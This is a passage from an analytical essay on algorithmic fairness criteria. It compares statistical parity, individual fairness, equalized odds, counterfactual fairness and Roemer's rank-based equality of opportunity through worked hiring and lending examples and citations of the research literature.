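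For the second case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, suppose each group has 100 candidates, 30 of them qualified, and a firm interviews 20 from each. It invites only qualified candidates from the first group and only unqualified ones from the second. All 20 pairs of invited candidates then match a qualified person with an unqualified one. Among those not invited, the first group has 10 qualified candidates and the second has 30, so at least 20 more pairs are mismatched, for a total of at least 40 out of 100. If the firm instead picks at random from the second group, a typical draw of six qualified and 14 unqualified people leads to at least 28 mismatched pairs. If it invites only qualified candidates from both groups, all 100 pairs can match.

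In the third case, where the advertiser targets a subset, each interested person who sees the ad is paired with an uninterested person from the other group who also sees it.

Dwork and colleagues describe a more troubling version of this. Suppose an advertiser must satisfy parity between people with and without HIV, but wants to avoid customers who have AIDS. It can put everyone with AIDS into one category, add an equal share of the HIV-negative population, and refuse to do business with anyone in it. An agreeing pairing then matches each person with AIDS to an HIV-negative person whom the advertiser turned away only to balance the rates.

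Even a single pair can mislead. Dwork and colleagues describe a tactic they call reverse tokenism, in which a bank accused of discrimination points to an obviously better-qualified applicant from the other group whom it also rejected. The bank is showing one pair from an agreeing pairing. It can prepare this defense by rejecting one applicant who would have been a good customer.

### When similar treatment leads to parity

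As G shows, parity doesn't imply the Lipschitz condition. Parity constrains only two averages, while the condition constrains every pair of people.

The converse depends on how different the groups are. The transport cost of a coupling is the average distance between partners, and the earthmover distance between the groups is the lowest transport cost of any coupling. Dwork and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that a classifier satisfying the Lipschitz condition has a parity gap no larger than the earthmover distance.

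They prove this with linear programming but remark that a direct argument with couplings also works. Take any coupling $\pi$ of groups A and B, which have $n$ and $m$ members. Because it uses up each group exactly,

$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \frac{M(i)}{n} - \sum_j \frac{M(j)}{m} = \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,\big(M(i) - M(j)\big).$$

The parity gap is therefore at most the average difference between partners' chances. By the Lipschitz condition, this is at most the average distance between partners:

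$$|r_A - r_B| \le \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,|M(i) - M(j)| \le \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,d(i,j).$$

This holds for every coupling, including the cheapest, which proves the theorem.

The earthmover distance is zero among the twenty applicants because each can be paired with someone in the other group who has the same score. Any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition therefore gives both partners the same chance of selection, and so also satisfies parity. Here, parity follows from treating similar people similarly, but an observer who knows only the selection rates can't tell whether it came about that way.

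The second half of the theorem is that when no distance exceeds 1, some classifier that satisfies the condition has a parity gap equal to the earthmover distance. Suppose A had only applicants with scores 6 to 10 and B only applicants with scores 1 to 5. The pairing with the smallest average distance would put partners five points apart, at a distance of 5/9. The graded lottery would select 7/9 of A and 2/9 of B, a parity gap that is also 5/9.

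In a lending example by Dwork and colleagues, nine tenths of a minority have low credit scores, compared with one tenth of the majority. If the distance between two people is 0 when they are in the same credit category and 1 otherwise, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8. A lender could satisfy the Lipschitz condition while offering its better loan to 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting message, which would drive away most of the minority and few others. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the condition may fail to prevent some unfair practices when the groups are far apart. They also describe a form of affirmative action that imposes parity and relaxes the condition between groups.

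### The cheapest agreeing pairing

A classifier that satisfies parity usually has many agreeing pairings, and we can ask how alike partners are in the best of them. The choice of partners among the accepted doesn't affect the options among the rejected, so we can minimize the two costs separately. If $r$ is the selection rate, the lowest transport cost of an agreeing pairing is

$$C = r\,W(A_1, B_1) + (1-r)\,W(A_0, B_0),$$

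where $A_1$ and $B_1$ are the accepted members of the two groups, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the rejected members, and $W$ is the earthmover distance between two sets of people.

We now measure distance in score points. Under F, the accepted applicants have the same scores in both groups, as do the rejected, so both terms are zero. Under G, the in-order pairing described earlier puts partners five points apart. No other matching reduces the average distance. Every accepted member of A scores higher than every accepted member of B, so the average difference is always 8 − 3 = 5. Among the rejected, every member of B scores higher than every member of A, and the average difference is again 5, so the cost is 5.

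Another employer might accept the top five applicants in A but, unable to judge the applications from B, take every second person there and happen to get those with even scores.

| | Classifier F | Even scores in B | Classifier G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheapest agreeing pairing, points per pair | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pairing by equal score, points per pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
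| Random pairing, points per pair | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Discordant pairs, out of the ten with equal scores | 0 | 4 | 10 |

So under G, the best agreeing pairing is worse than pairing people at random. Its cost of 5 is the highest possible for any pairing of these twenty applicants. The third and fourth rows don't change because they don't depend on the decisions.

If the groups have different score distributions, even the closest overall pairing leaves some distance between partners, and the classifier isn't to blame for that. A better measure is $C$ minus the earthmover distance between the whole groups, which is the distance added by requiring partners to receive the same decision.

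In Remark 3.6 of their paper, Kim and colleagues suggest that if two models have similar levels of parity or accuracy, one should prefer the model whose matching has the lower transport cost. They use squared distances, which would give 0 for F and 25 for G, and illustrate the idea with continuous versions of the same two classifiers.

The fair matching function isn't unique when many people share a score. With yes/no decisions, every agreeing pairing qualifies. For F, the average difference within pairs could be anywhere from 0 to 2.4 points, depending on which pairing the software returns. Choosing the agreeing pairing with the smallest average difference removes this ambiguity. I expect the ambiguity to matter less for models with continuous scores, where ties are rarer.

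A low cost also doesn't show that a rule is sensible, because distances measure how alike people are, not who deserves the job. A rule that accepted people with scores from 1 to 5 in both groups and rejected everyone else would have a cost of zero, just like F.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds is a stricter group criterion that takes people's true outcomes into account. In lending, it requires equal approval rates across groups among those who would repay, and also among those who would not. However, it does not ensure that the paired people are alike.

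Equalized odds requires equal selection rates across groups among people who would repay, and also among those who would not. We can therefore apply the proof that a pairing with identical decisions exists to each of these sets separately. Within each set, people can be paired across groups so that partners have the same true outcome and receive the same decision, but nothing ensures that they are alike in other ways.

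Suppose again that the job applicants who would do well are those with scores of 6 or more. An employer accepts applicants with scores of 8, 9 and 10 in group A and 6, 7 and 8 in group B. This satisfies equalized odds, because the employer accepts 60% of the good applicants and none of the others in each group. But the employer rejects the two best applicants in B, and when applicants with equal scores are paired, four of the ten pairs receive different decisions. If both people in every pair must receive the same decision, their scores differ by at least 1.2 points on average. Equalized odds rules out G, but it permits a milder form of the same behavior among qualified applicants.

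When the share of people with a good outcome, called the base rate, differs between groups, some pairs must contain people with different outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* has a hypothetical example in which 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay a mortgage on time, but only 200 of 2,000 young workers do. The base rates are 33.3% and 10%, so any pairing of the whole groups must match people with different outcomes in at least 23.3% of pairs.

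Suppose the bank selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the selection rates are 43.3% and 34%. In general, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the base rates, $t$ is the selection rate among people with a good outcome and $f$ is the rate among the rest, then

$$r_A - r_B = (p_A - p_B)(t - f).$$

Here this is 23.3% × 40% = 9.3%. Parity and equalized odds can therefore both hold only if the base rates are equal or $t = f$. If $t = f$, people who would repay are no more likely to be approved than people who would not.

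The bank could restore parity at 30% by selecting 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 25.6% of the young workers who would not, while still selecting 70% of those who would repay in each group. About 78% of the selected experienced workers would then repay, compared with 23% of the selected young workers, so the partners would have different outcomes in at least 54% of the pairs of selected people. Across all pairs, selected or not, the minimum is still 23.3%, the same as without any requirement that decisions agree. If we count people as different only when one would repay and the other would not, parity does not force the paired people to be any less alike here.

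Kim and colleagues use this connection when choosing how to pair people for training a model. They penalize matches between people with different outcomes and argue that a model that treats matched people similarly will come closer to equalized odds. But when base rates differ between groups, some matched people must have different outcomes, no matter how large the penalty is.

### Who supplies the metric

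All of this depends on the similarity metric, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test scores, often without publishing them.

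It is very important that the metric not come from the party being audited. For any classifier without a lottery, one can define the distance between two people as 0 if they receive the same decision and 1 if they don't. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the classifier meets the Lipschitz condition, and every agreeing pairing has a total distance of zero, so G would pass perfectly. A company that can choose the metric after making its decisions can therefore fair-wash with similarity as easily as with pairings.

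Subtler choices have similar effects. Kim and colleagues compute distances from all the characteristics in a dataset, after rescaling the numerical ones to run from 0 to 1 and giving each category its own column. A mismatch in a characteristic with several categories, such as marital status, then adds 2 to the squared distance, while the largest possible difference in age adds 1. This weighting is convenient for experiments, but a lender or employer has no obvious reason to use it.

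Alternatively, Dwork and colleagues suggest asking an expert panel about selected pairs and estimating the other distances from the answers. Later researchers have developed methods for learning metrics from human judgments, on the theory that people can recognize similar cases even if they can't state a rule. Fleisher considers this promising but objects that averaging over many judges removes only random errors. If most judges underrate the same group, a larger panel will reproduce the bias more precisely. He recommends combining learned metrics with group criteria such as parity, which can reveal biases that show up only in the aggregate.

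### Past injustice in the metric

Even an unbiased panel may rely on test scores that reflect unequal schooling. The usual reply is that the similarity metric can adjust for this. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, gives the example of an admissions panel that believes adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The panel could treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to one from the other group who scored 1600. An exam score might also indicate more ability if the applicant took the exam in a second language.

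If a 5 in group B is worth a 7 in group A, we can adjust for this by adding two points to every score in B. In the closest possible pairing, paired people's adjusted scores then differ by an average of 2 points. Pairing only people who get the same decision from F doesn't increase this average. Doing the same for G raises it by 3 points, to 5. The adjustment narrows the difference between the classifiers, but G remains worse.

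Fleisher worries that the opposite adjustment would satisfy the mathematical condition equally well. He describes a university that learns from past admissions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. Another university adds points to Black applicants' scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to test preparation. Each could construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Fleisher thinks the second university's policy is clearly better, and that only a prior moral judgment about the use of race can explain why.

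I find this a convincing objection to defining fairness in terms of similarity. It is a weaker objection to using similarity to check pairings, because a decision maker who publishes a metric must at least state which differences they consider relevant, and others can then dispute that choice.

### Is individual fairness an independent standard?

Fleisher also argues that similar treatment isn't sufficient for fairness. An admissions system that rejects everyone treats all similar applicants similarly, yet capable applicants could rightly complain. One could reply that rejecting everyone is wrong for some reason other than unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that notions of fairness should be based on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. Under G, two applicants with a 10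 who received opposite decisions would be such evidence, but rejecting everyone produces no such pair. Fleisher anticipates the reply and rejects it, partly because a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair would not seem to be misusing the word.

Binns questions whether individual fairness is really about individuals. Once a model's features and metric are fixed, it treats everyone with the same features identically, so it generalizes about the group of people who share them. F, for example, treats two applicants with a 5 the same way even if one of them took the test while ill. Judging people case by case would require information and reasoning that no fixed set of features provides.

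He concludes that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, and that apparent conflicts come from unstated assumptions about why groups differ. An admissions panel that attributes the whole difference in scores to discrimination can justify either parity or an adjusted metric.

Theorem 3.3 shows when these two choices agree. If the adjustment makes the two groups' distributions identical, the earthmover distance between them is zero, and every rule that meets the Lipschitz condition also satisfies parity. If the distributions still differ, a rule can meet the Lipschitz condition and violate parity, even if everyone agrees on the moral question. With two points added to the scores in B, a single cut-off at 6 would accept seven applicants from B and five from A.

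## Counterfactuals: whether causation picks out one correct pairing

Adding two points to every score in group B makes sense only if something caused those scores to be two points lower. If so, an applicant from B with a 5 would have scored 7 as a member of A, and we can pair her with an applicant from A who has a 7 without judging how similar the two are. Causation might therefore determine one correct pairing. If parity guaranteed that applicants paired this way received the same decision, we could learn a lot about individuals from it.

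### Structural causal models

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model of this kind contains observable variables, such as group membership and test scores, and background variables, which nobody observes and which no observable variable causes. It also has an equation for each observable variable that computes its value from its causes. For the applicants' scores, the equation could be

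$$\text{score} = U - 2\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{group B}\}.$$

The background variable $U$ stands for everything else that determines the score, which we can loosely call ability.

To find out what an applicant from B who scored 5 would have scored as a member of A, we first infer from what we observe that her background variable $U$ is 7. We then replace B with A in the equation, keep $U$ fixed and compute the new score, which is 7. Often several values of $U$ fit the observations, and the answer is then a probability for each possible score.

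Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's decision be the same as it would have been had their group membership been different. If $S$ is group membership and $X$ is everything else we observe about the person, this means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s} = y \mid X = x, S = s) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'} = y \mid X = x, S = s)$$

for every decision $y$ and every other group $s'$. The subscript $S \leftarrow s'$ means that we set group membership to $s'$ in the equations.

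A decision always meets this requirement if it depends only on things that group membership does not cause. For example, an employer could accept everyone with $U \ge 6$, which means a cut-off of 6 in A and 4 in B. A rule that ignores group membership can violate the requirement. Kusner and colleagues describe a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the color of the car will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both color and race in an ordinary regression will in effect set prices by aggressiveness alone, which is counterfactually fair.

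### The pairing that a causal model supplies

De Lara and colleagues point out that a causal model of this kind is also a coupling, because it pairs each person's actual characteristics with the ones they would have had in the other group. By their Proposition 15, a rule is counterfactually fair exactly when it gives both members of every pair the same decision, apart from pairs with total probability zero. This is the condition for an agreeing pairing, except that the causal model has already fixed the pairs.

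The hypothetical partners in this coupling may not resemble the actual members of the other group. They have the same distribution of characteristics as the actual members if none of the other characteristics causes group membership and group membership shares no hidden causes with them. Under these conditions, counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity (Proposition 16), because agreement under any coupling of the two groups implies equal selection rates. The converse is false. For example, if group membership has no effect on test scores, the causal model pairs applicants with equal scores, and classifier G gives some of these pairs different decisions.

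De Lara and colleagues think the conditions almost always hold in fairness problems, because a person's sex or race usually has no observable causes. But the conditions would fail for the twenty applicants if B's scores really were two points too low. As members of A, the applicants from B would have scored 3 to 12, and nobody in A scored 11 or 12. This could happen if only the more able members of B apply. Accepting everyone with $U \ge 6$ is then counterfactually fair but violates parity, because it selects more applicants from B than from A.

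A much larger gap appears in an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) derived a causal diagram partly from data and partly from background assumptions. The diagram has no causal path from race to the score, so they conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet the share of defendants scoring above 5 out of 10 is about 25 percentage points higher among African-Americans than among everyone else. They attribute the whole gap to common causes of race and the score, possibly including place of residence, and argue that it should still count as unfair. The finding of counterfactual fairness depends heavily on the diagram. Their own introductory example has an arrow from race to criminal record, to allow for biased judges, and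 with such an arrow the score could easily fail the test.

Where the conditions do hold, a parity gap rules out counterfactual fairness. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate school. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap violates counterfactual fairness if there are no hidden common causes. However, women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, and men's and women's admission rates within departments did not differ significantly. A modified criterion by Kusner and colleagues allows sex to affect admission through the choice of department and requires only equal rates within each department.

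Even when selection rates are equal within each department, a committee might ignore sex or might favor men in some cases and women in others. Bhadane and colleagues compare a criterion based on such rates with stricter causal ones, including one that forbids any applicant's decision to depend on sex once the department is fixed. They prove that, without hidden common causes, any observable data compatible with one criterion are compatible with the others. Records of sex, department and decision therefore can't show that the rates are fair but the individual decisions are not.

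### The claim that the two criteria are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that parity gives us counterfactual fairness almost for free. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Background variables must be independent of group membership.
2. Someone who has only a predictor, and no causal model, may choose a model and a method for estimating its background variables.
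3. If the predictor satisfies parity, its output is independent of group membership, so we can use the output itself as the estimate of the background variable.
4. A new predictor that simply returns this variable does not change when we change group membership and hold the variable fixed. It is therefore counterfactually fair.

They also prove that counterfactual fairness implies parity, and conclude that the two are basically equivalent.

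Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simple case where background variables are independent of group membership. He objects mainly to using the predictor's output as a background variable, because the output is a mathematical construct and calling it an estimate of a hidden cause does not make it one.

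If the hidden variable is "gets the job" under classifier G, the model implies score changes that we have no reason to believe except that they make G look fair. An applicant from A with a 10 would also have got the job as a member of B. Since G accepts only the applicants in B with scores 1 to 5, the model implies that she would have scored at least five points lower as a member of B. It also implies that an applicant from A with a 1 would have scored at least 6.

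Taken literally, Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is defensible as a claim that a suitable model exists. To write one down in full, we give each person the hidden trait "accepted" with probability $r$, regardless of group, and then draw their characteristics at random from the members of their group who received the corresponding decision. This model reproduces the data in both groups, and nobody's decision would change if their group did. But it only restates, in causal language, the proof that an agreeing pairing exists.

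It is a mistake to infer that the causal pairing agrees because some pairing does. Rosenblatt and Witter come close to acknowledging this when they contrast their result with one by Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness under a given causal model. They explain that their own setting differs because they "can build a causal model of our choice". Silva notes that an adversary can choose a model that fits the data equally well but makes the predictor unfair. A model in which group membership doesn't affect scores is enough to make G unfair.

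*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), published after this reply, still repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result and uses it as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a more careful equivalence between counterfactual fairness and parity. It assumes that one can recover a variable $V$, such as ability, from a person's group and characteristics. The counterfactual keeps $V$ fixed and redraws any noise, such as whether a distracting neighbor affected someone's homework. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to parity among people with the same $V$, which is much stricter than ordinary parity and depends on having the right $V$.

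### A case that data cannot settle

Silva's counterexample to the equivalence uses normal distributions. In a simple version, each person has two feature values, one they would have as a member of A and one they would have as a member of B. Both values follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is $\rho$. Group membership is unrelated to either value. The decision maker sees only the value for the person's actual group and accepts everyone whose value is above 0, so each group's selection rate is 50%.

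A person's decision would change if their two numbers have opposite signs. To find out how often this happens, write the number for B as

$$X_B = \rho X_A + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is an independent standard normal variable. If we plot $X_A$ against $Z$, the cloud of people looks the same from every direction. The lines $X_A = 0$ and $X_B = 0$ both pass through its center and cross at an angle of $\arccos(\rho)$. The people whose numbers have opposite signs lie in two opposite wedges, each with this angle, so their share of the full circle is

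$$\frac{2\arccos(\rho)}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Selection rate in each group | People whose decision would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |

We cannot learn $\rho$ from data, because we never observe both numbers for the same person. A larger sample would not help. Neither would an experiment that somehow assigned group membership at random, because we would get two identical bell curves without learning how the numbers in one are paired with the numbers in the other.

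We can get $\rho = 1$ by assuming that a single background variable determines both numbers and that both increase with it. Silva warns that this is easy to assume by accident. For example, the equation $X = S + \varepsilon$ implies that the same $\varepsilon$ would apply to a person in either group. Using a separate $\varepsilon$ for each group instead can leave all observable data unchanged. He concludes that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, but not on its own.

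Even $\rho = 1$ isn't enough for every decision rule. A decision maker who accepts positive numbers in A and negative numbers in B would select half of each group, but everyone's decision would change with their group. Silva's example where the two criteria coincide also requires the prediction to be a linear function of the feature and group membership, which excludes this reversal.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, proposes separating the parts of a causal model that experiments can typically test from the choice of how outcomes are related across hypothetical worlds. He calls that choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". In the bell-curve example, the analyst would state a value of $\rho$ as an assumption.

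### When optimal transport finds the causal pairing

De Lara and colleagues suggest using optimal transport when nobody knows the causal model. They choose the pairing that minimizes the average squared distance, which in some cases is provably the causal pairing.

The main case is a linear additive model, in which each characteristic is a weighted sum of its causes plus a background term. Changing someone's group then shifts their characteristics by a vector $w$ that is the same for everyone. By Corollary 13, optimal transport recovers this shift if the characteristics have continuous distributions with finite variance and group membership meets the two conditions above. This is because, for any coupling, the average squared distance between partners is at least the squared distance between the two groups' averages, which is $\|w\|^2$. Only the shift attains this minimum.

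The paper compares the methods on data from more than 20,000 US law students, using entrance-exam scores and college grades. A linear causal model and optimal transport paired Black and white students in fairly similar ways. But the linear model gave some students a counterfactual grade average above the maximum of 4.0, so it can't be exactly right. Optimal transport matched unusual students poorly.

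Example 6 shows that optimal transport and the causal model can pair people differently. Suppose a person's first characteristic is the same in either group, but belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 raises the second by the square of the first. Consider two members of group 0 with characteristics (1, 1) and (2, 0). Their causal partners are (1, 2) and (2, 4), at squared distances of 1 and 16, for a total of 17. Swapping the partners gives squared distances of 10 and 5, for a total of 15. Optimal transport minimizes this total, so it produces a different pairing from the causal one.

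With a single characteristic, optimal transport always pairs people in rank order. In the bell-curve example, this amounts to assuming $\rho = 1$, so the method would show no changed decisions even if the true share were one half. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this kind of ordering to several characteristics and shows that such assumptions can determine the counterfactuals. It also notes that independence between the background variables and the observed causes is not enough by itself to determine them.

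The choice of counterpart can affect individual decisions. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a person with a predicted probability of 18.2%. Their counterpart in the other group would get 61.4% under one causal diagram, 56.3% under another and 56.5% under ordinary optimal transport. If the cut-off were 60%, the decision would change only under the first diagram.

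### Bounds on the share of people affected

Without knowing the pairing, we can still ask how many decisions could depend on group membership. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies this problem for product changes and social programs. If half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half the users from clicking and made the other half start. Kallus proves that the share of people harmed is unknowable except in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under one of the designs.

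Here, harm would mean that a person gets the favorable decision as a member of A but would not get it as a member of B. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the selection rates in A and B among people with background characteristics $z$. Kallus's bounds are then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{p(Z)-q(Z),\,0\}\big] \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p(Z),\,1-q(Z)\}\big].$$

These are the earlier limits on discordant pairs, restricted to one direction and applied separately at each value of $z$. They are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is valid without further assumptions. The table shows how much background characteristics can narrow these limits when the overall rate is 50% in both groups.

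| Selection rates known to the auditor | Accepted as A but rejected as B |
| --- | --- |
| Only the overall rates | 0% to 50% |
| 90% in both groups for people born before some year, 10% in both for the rest | 0% to 10% |
| 70% in A and 30% in B for people born before that year, 30% in A and 70% in B for the rest | 20% to 50% |

In the last two rows, half of each group was born before the year in question. The last row proves that at least 20% of people would lose a favorable decision and at least as many would gain one, even though the overall rates are equal.

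But group membership must not affect the characteristics, and within each category, membership must be unrelated to the decisions people would receive in either group. Year of birth may qualify, but income, education and test scores often won't. If test scores did qualify for the twenty applicants, the bounds would meet at 0% under F and at 50% under G.

Kawakami and Tian (2026) derive similar bounds for numerical outcomes in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*. The average squared difference between a person's actual and counterfactual outcome is smallest when everyone would keep their rank and largest when ranks would reverse. In the bell-curve example it equals $2 - 2\rho$, so it can range from 0 to 4. They suggest that preserved ranks are plausible when both outcomes increase with the same underlying trait.

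For yes/no outcomes, their version of this assumption means that either nobody would lose the favorable decision or nobody would gain it. If selection rates are equal, the number of people who would lose it must equal the number who would gain it, so both must be zero. An auditor who applies the assumption to decisions that satisfy parity has therefore assumed that they are counterfactually fair.

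Estimates from real data can span a wide range even with a causal diagram. For women charged with a misdemeanor who had at most two prior charges, Rho and colleagues estimate that being male would have raised the probability of a high COMPAS score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. This 95% interval reflects both limited data and what the diagram leaves undetermined. It indicates the direction of the effect, but the size remains very uncertain.

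### Whether the question has a clear meaning

So far we have assumed that "had this person been of another race" describes a definite situation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, dispute this kind of assumption for sex. A causal model treats sex as something one could change by itself and then traces the effects, but they argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. In the running example, if attending worse schools is part of what it means to belong to B, we can't sensibly ask how membership affected someone's score apart from the schools.

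*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of philosophy and social science, and warns of misleading results in high-stakes uses. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. She argues that calling an action discriminatory both describes and judges it, so no causal comparison can detect discrimination without a moral theory of what people in these categories are owed.

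Silva rejects the argument that, because no single intervention changes every aspect of race, no aspect can be a cause. This seems right, but the analyst must still decide which aspect to change. Many researchers change only the race that a decision maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant approach in causal inference and note that its users commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment.

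Changing only the perceived group is a fairly clear comparison, because the rest of the application stays the same. It pairs a 5 in B with a 5 in A, and G fails it for every applicant. But it can't reveal a disadvantage that arose before the application. If worse schools lowered the scores of applicants from B by two points, changing the schooling as well would pair a 5 in B with a 7 in A. F rejects the 5 and accepts the 7, so it fails this second comparison even though it passes the first.

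## Rank within the group, and the case for statistical parity

An employer who believes that worse schools lowered the scores in group B can correct for this by comparing applicants by rank within their own group, without estimating how many points were lost. Pairing by rank matches the top tenth of A with the top tenth of B, the next tenth with the next tenth, and so on. If the employer accepts the same share of each group, starting from the top, both members of every pair receive the same decision.

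Among the twenty applicants considered so far, equal rank meant equal score. Now suppose that A's ten applicants score 4 to 13 and B's score 1 to 10, so the two members of each rank pair are three points apart. An employer who accepts the top five of each group takes scores 9 to 13 from A and 6 to 10 from B. Both members of every rank pair get the same decision. But seven scores, 4 to 10, occur in both groups, and three of the seven pairs with equal scores are discordant, because at 6, 7 and 8 the employer accepts the applicant from B and rejects the one from A.

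The table compares this rule with a single cut-off and with a version of classifier G for the new scores.

| Rule | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Discordant rank pairs, out of 10 | Discordant equal-score pairs, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top five of each group | 50% | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone with 8 or more | 60% | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| Top five of A, bottom five of B | 50% | 50% | 10 | 4 |

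No sensible rule has zeros in both of the last two columns. If applicants with the same score must receive the same decision, and so must applicants with the same rank in their groups, then the B applicant who scored 10 must be treated like the A applicant who scored 10, who has the same rank as the B applicant who scored 7. In the same way, B's 7 must be treated like B's 4, through A's 7, and B's 4 like B's 1, through A's 4. The best and worst applicants in B would therefore have to receive the same decision.

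Transport cost does not settle which comparison to use. The average gap is three points whether we pair people by rank or pair equal scores wherever possible and match A's 11, 12 and 13 with B's 1, 2 and 3. If we square the gaps, rank pairing has the lower average, 9 against 30, but only because squaring gives more weight to a few large gaps than to many small ones, which is no reason to think that rank matters morally.

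### Why the scores differ

Which pairs should get the same decision depends on what causes the three-point gap between the groups. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) contrasts two worldviews from earlier research. On the view "we're all equal", any difference between the groups' score distributions comes from discrimination, bad data or other outside factors, so a 7 in B is worth a 10 in A. On the view "what you see is what you get", a 7 is a 7 in either group. We can't tell from the scores which view is right, because they are the same on both.

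The argument for rank pairing has three premises:

1. The groups had unequal opportunities to earn high scores, and this explains the difference between their scores.
2. Rank within a group reflects what individuals are responsible for, because it compares people only with others who had the same opportunities.
3. People who have done equally well in what they are responsible for deserve the same decision.

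It follows that people with equal ranks deserve equal decisions. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) describes earlier work that builds this into its definition of fairness, with a rule that prefers a person in one group to a person in another only if the first has a higher percentile within their own group than the second has within theirs.

### Roemer's account of effort

In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist Roemer (2002) defends comparing people by rank. He divides the causes of a person's success into circumstances, for which society does not hold her responsible, and effort, for which it does. People with the same circumstances form a type. Opportunities are equal when outcomes depend, as far as possible, only on effort.

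However, circumstances also affect effort. Children at poorly funded schools, for example, tend to complete fewer years of education. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 then puts someone at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer thinks it makes sense to say that the person in the disadvantaged type tried very hard and the person in the advantaged type did not. He therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their type.

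If $v^t(\pi,\varphi)$ is the outcome under policy $\varphi$ for people of type $t$ at rank $\pi$, he usually recommends the policy that maximizes

$$\int_0^1 \min_t v^t(\pi,\varphi)\, d\pi.$$

This formula takes the outcome of the type that does worst at each rank and averages these outcomes over all ranks. Roemer uses it for school budgets and taxes. If we count a job as 1 and a rejection as 0 in the hiring example, the formula gives the share of ranks at which the employer accepts both applicants. This share is 0.5 for the top five of each group (the most that ten jobs allow), 0.3 for the single cut-off and 0 for the version of G.

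Roemer (2013), in *Economic Development As Opportunity Equalization*, points out that many applications don't require measuring effort, because people's rank in the outcome itself can be used instead. Someone at the 80th percentile of income within his type then counts as having made an 80th-percentile effort. This may be reasonable for income, but for hiring decisions it would be circular. The five low scorers whom G accepts have the best outcomes in group B, so they would count as having tried the hardest, and we would pair them with the accepted applicants from A. Every rule that satisfies parity would pass this comparison. Pairing people by rank can therefore help us assess a decision only if the ranks come from a source other than the decision, such as a test score.

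### Do the groups capture unequal opportunities?

Unequal opportunities are a common reason for unequal scores. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, recount the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society where any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Their modern parallel is investment banking. If banks give women smaller portfolios and promote them more slowly, men will win a later contest for a senior job on qualifications alone.

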